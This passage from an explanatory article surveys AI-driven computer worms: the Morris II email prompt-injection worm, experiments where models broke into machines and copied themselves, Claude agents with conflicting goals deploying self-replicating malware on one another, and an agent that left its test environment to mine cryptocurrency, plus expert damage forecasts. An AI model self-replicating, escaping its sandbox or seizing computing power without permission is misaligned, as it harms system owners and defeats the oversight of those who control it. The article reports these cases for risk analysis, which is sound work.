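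Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judged the threat "less novel than it seems". The Toronto and May experiments had already shown models breaking into machines and installing copies of themselves. Anthropic's new finding was that much cheaper hardware could run the models.

### Has either kind of worm appeared outside a laboratory?

As of October 2026, no public evidence shows an AI-driven worm spreading in the real world. In August, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* described Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had found no self-copying AI program in the wild as of October.

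Neither statement rules one out. People would probably notice Morris II, because infected emails contain a visible list of stolen information. A worm like Toronto's would be harder to notice, since it exploits the same kinds of weaknesses as a human intruder. Companies that sell access to AI models would not see it in their records, because it would never send them a request.

Those companies do see people using their models to attack others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of attackers misusing Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic argues that the greater danger is that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets at every stage, not just that it helps them develop exploits. These are attacks by people with AI assistance, not by a worm that chooses its own targets after release.

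AI can also produce an ordinary worm. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports on an Anthropic experiment with three copies of a Claude model. Each had to convert a shared program into a different programming language, and these conflicting goals led them to use self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to reflect behaviour it had seen in real deployments, but the malware appeared in a test. Such malware may not need a language model to spread once an agent has written it. It would then use fixed methods, as WannaCry did, and patching the flaws it exploited could stop it.

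Live Science also mentions a December 2025 study by scientists in China with links to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Like an AI worm, the agent took computing power without permission, but that is not the same as copying itself to new machines.

Morris II is technically close to real use because an attacker needs only an email and a prompt that works on the victim's assistant. Its spread depends on how many assistants reply without review, and it offers an attacker little profit. The Toronto design could be far more valuable to an attacker, but someone would have to rebuild the harness and make it work against active defences.

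An ordinary worm with an AI-developed exploit may cause serious damage before either of these two does. GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti, includes a 2025 survey of experts and forecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI had made elite exploits widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

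The survey predates the release of Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, brings the survey's assumption closer to being true, although not every complete exploit is elite.
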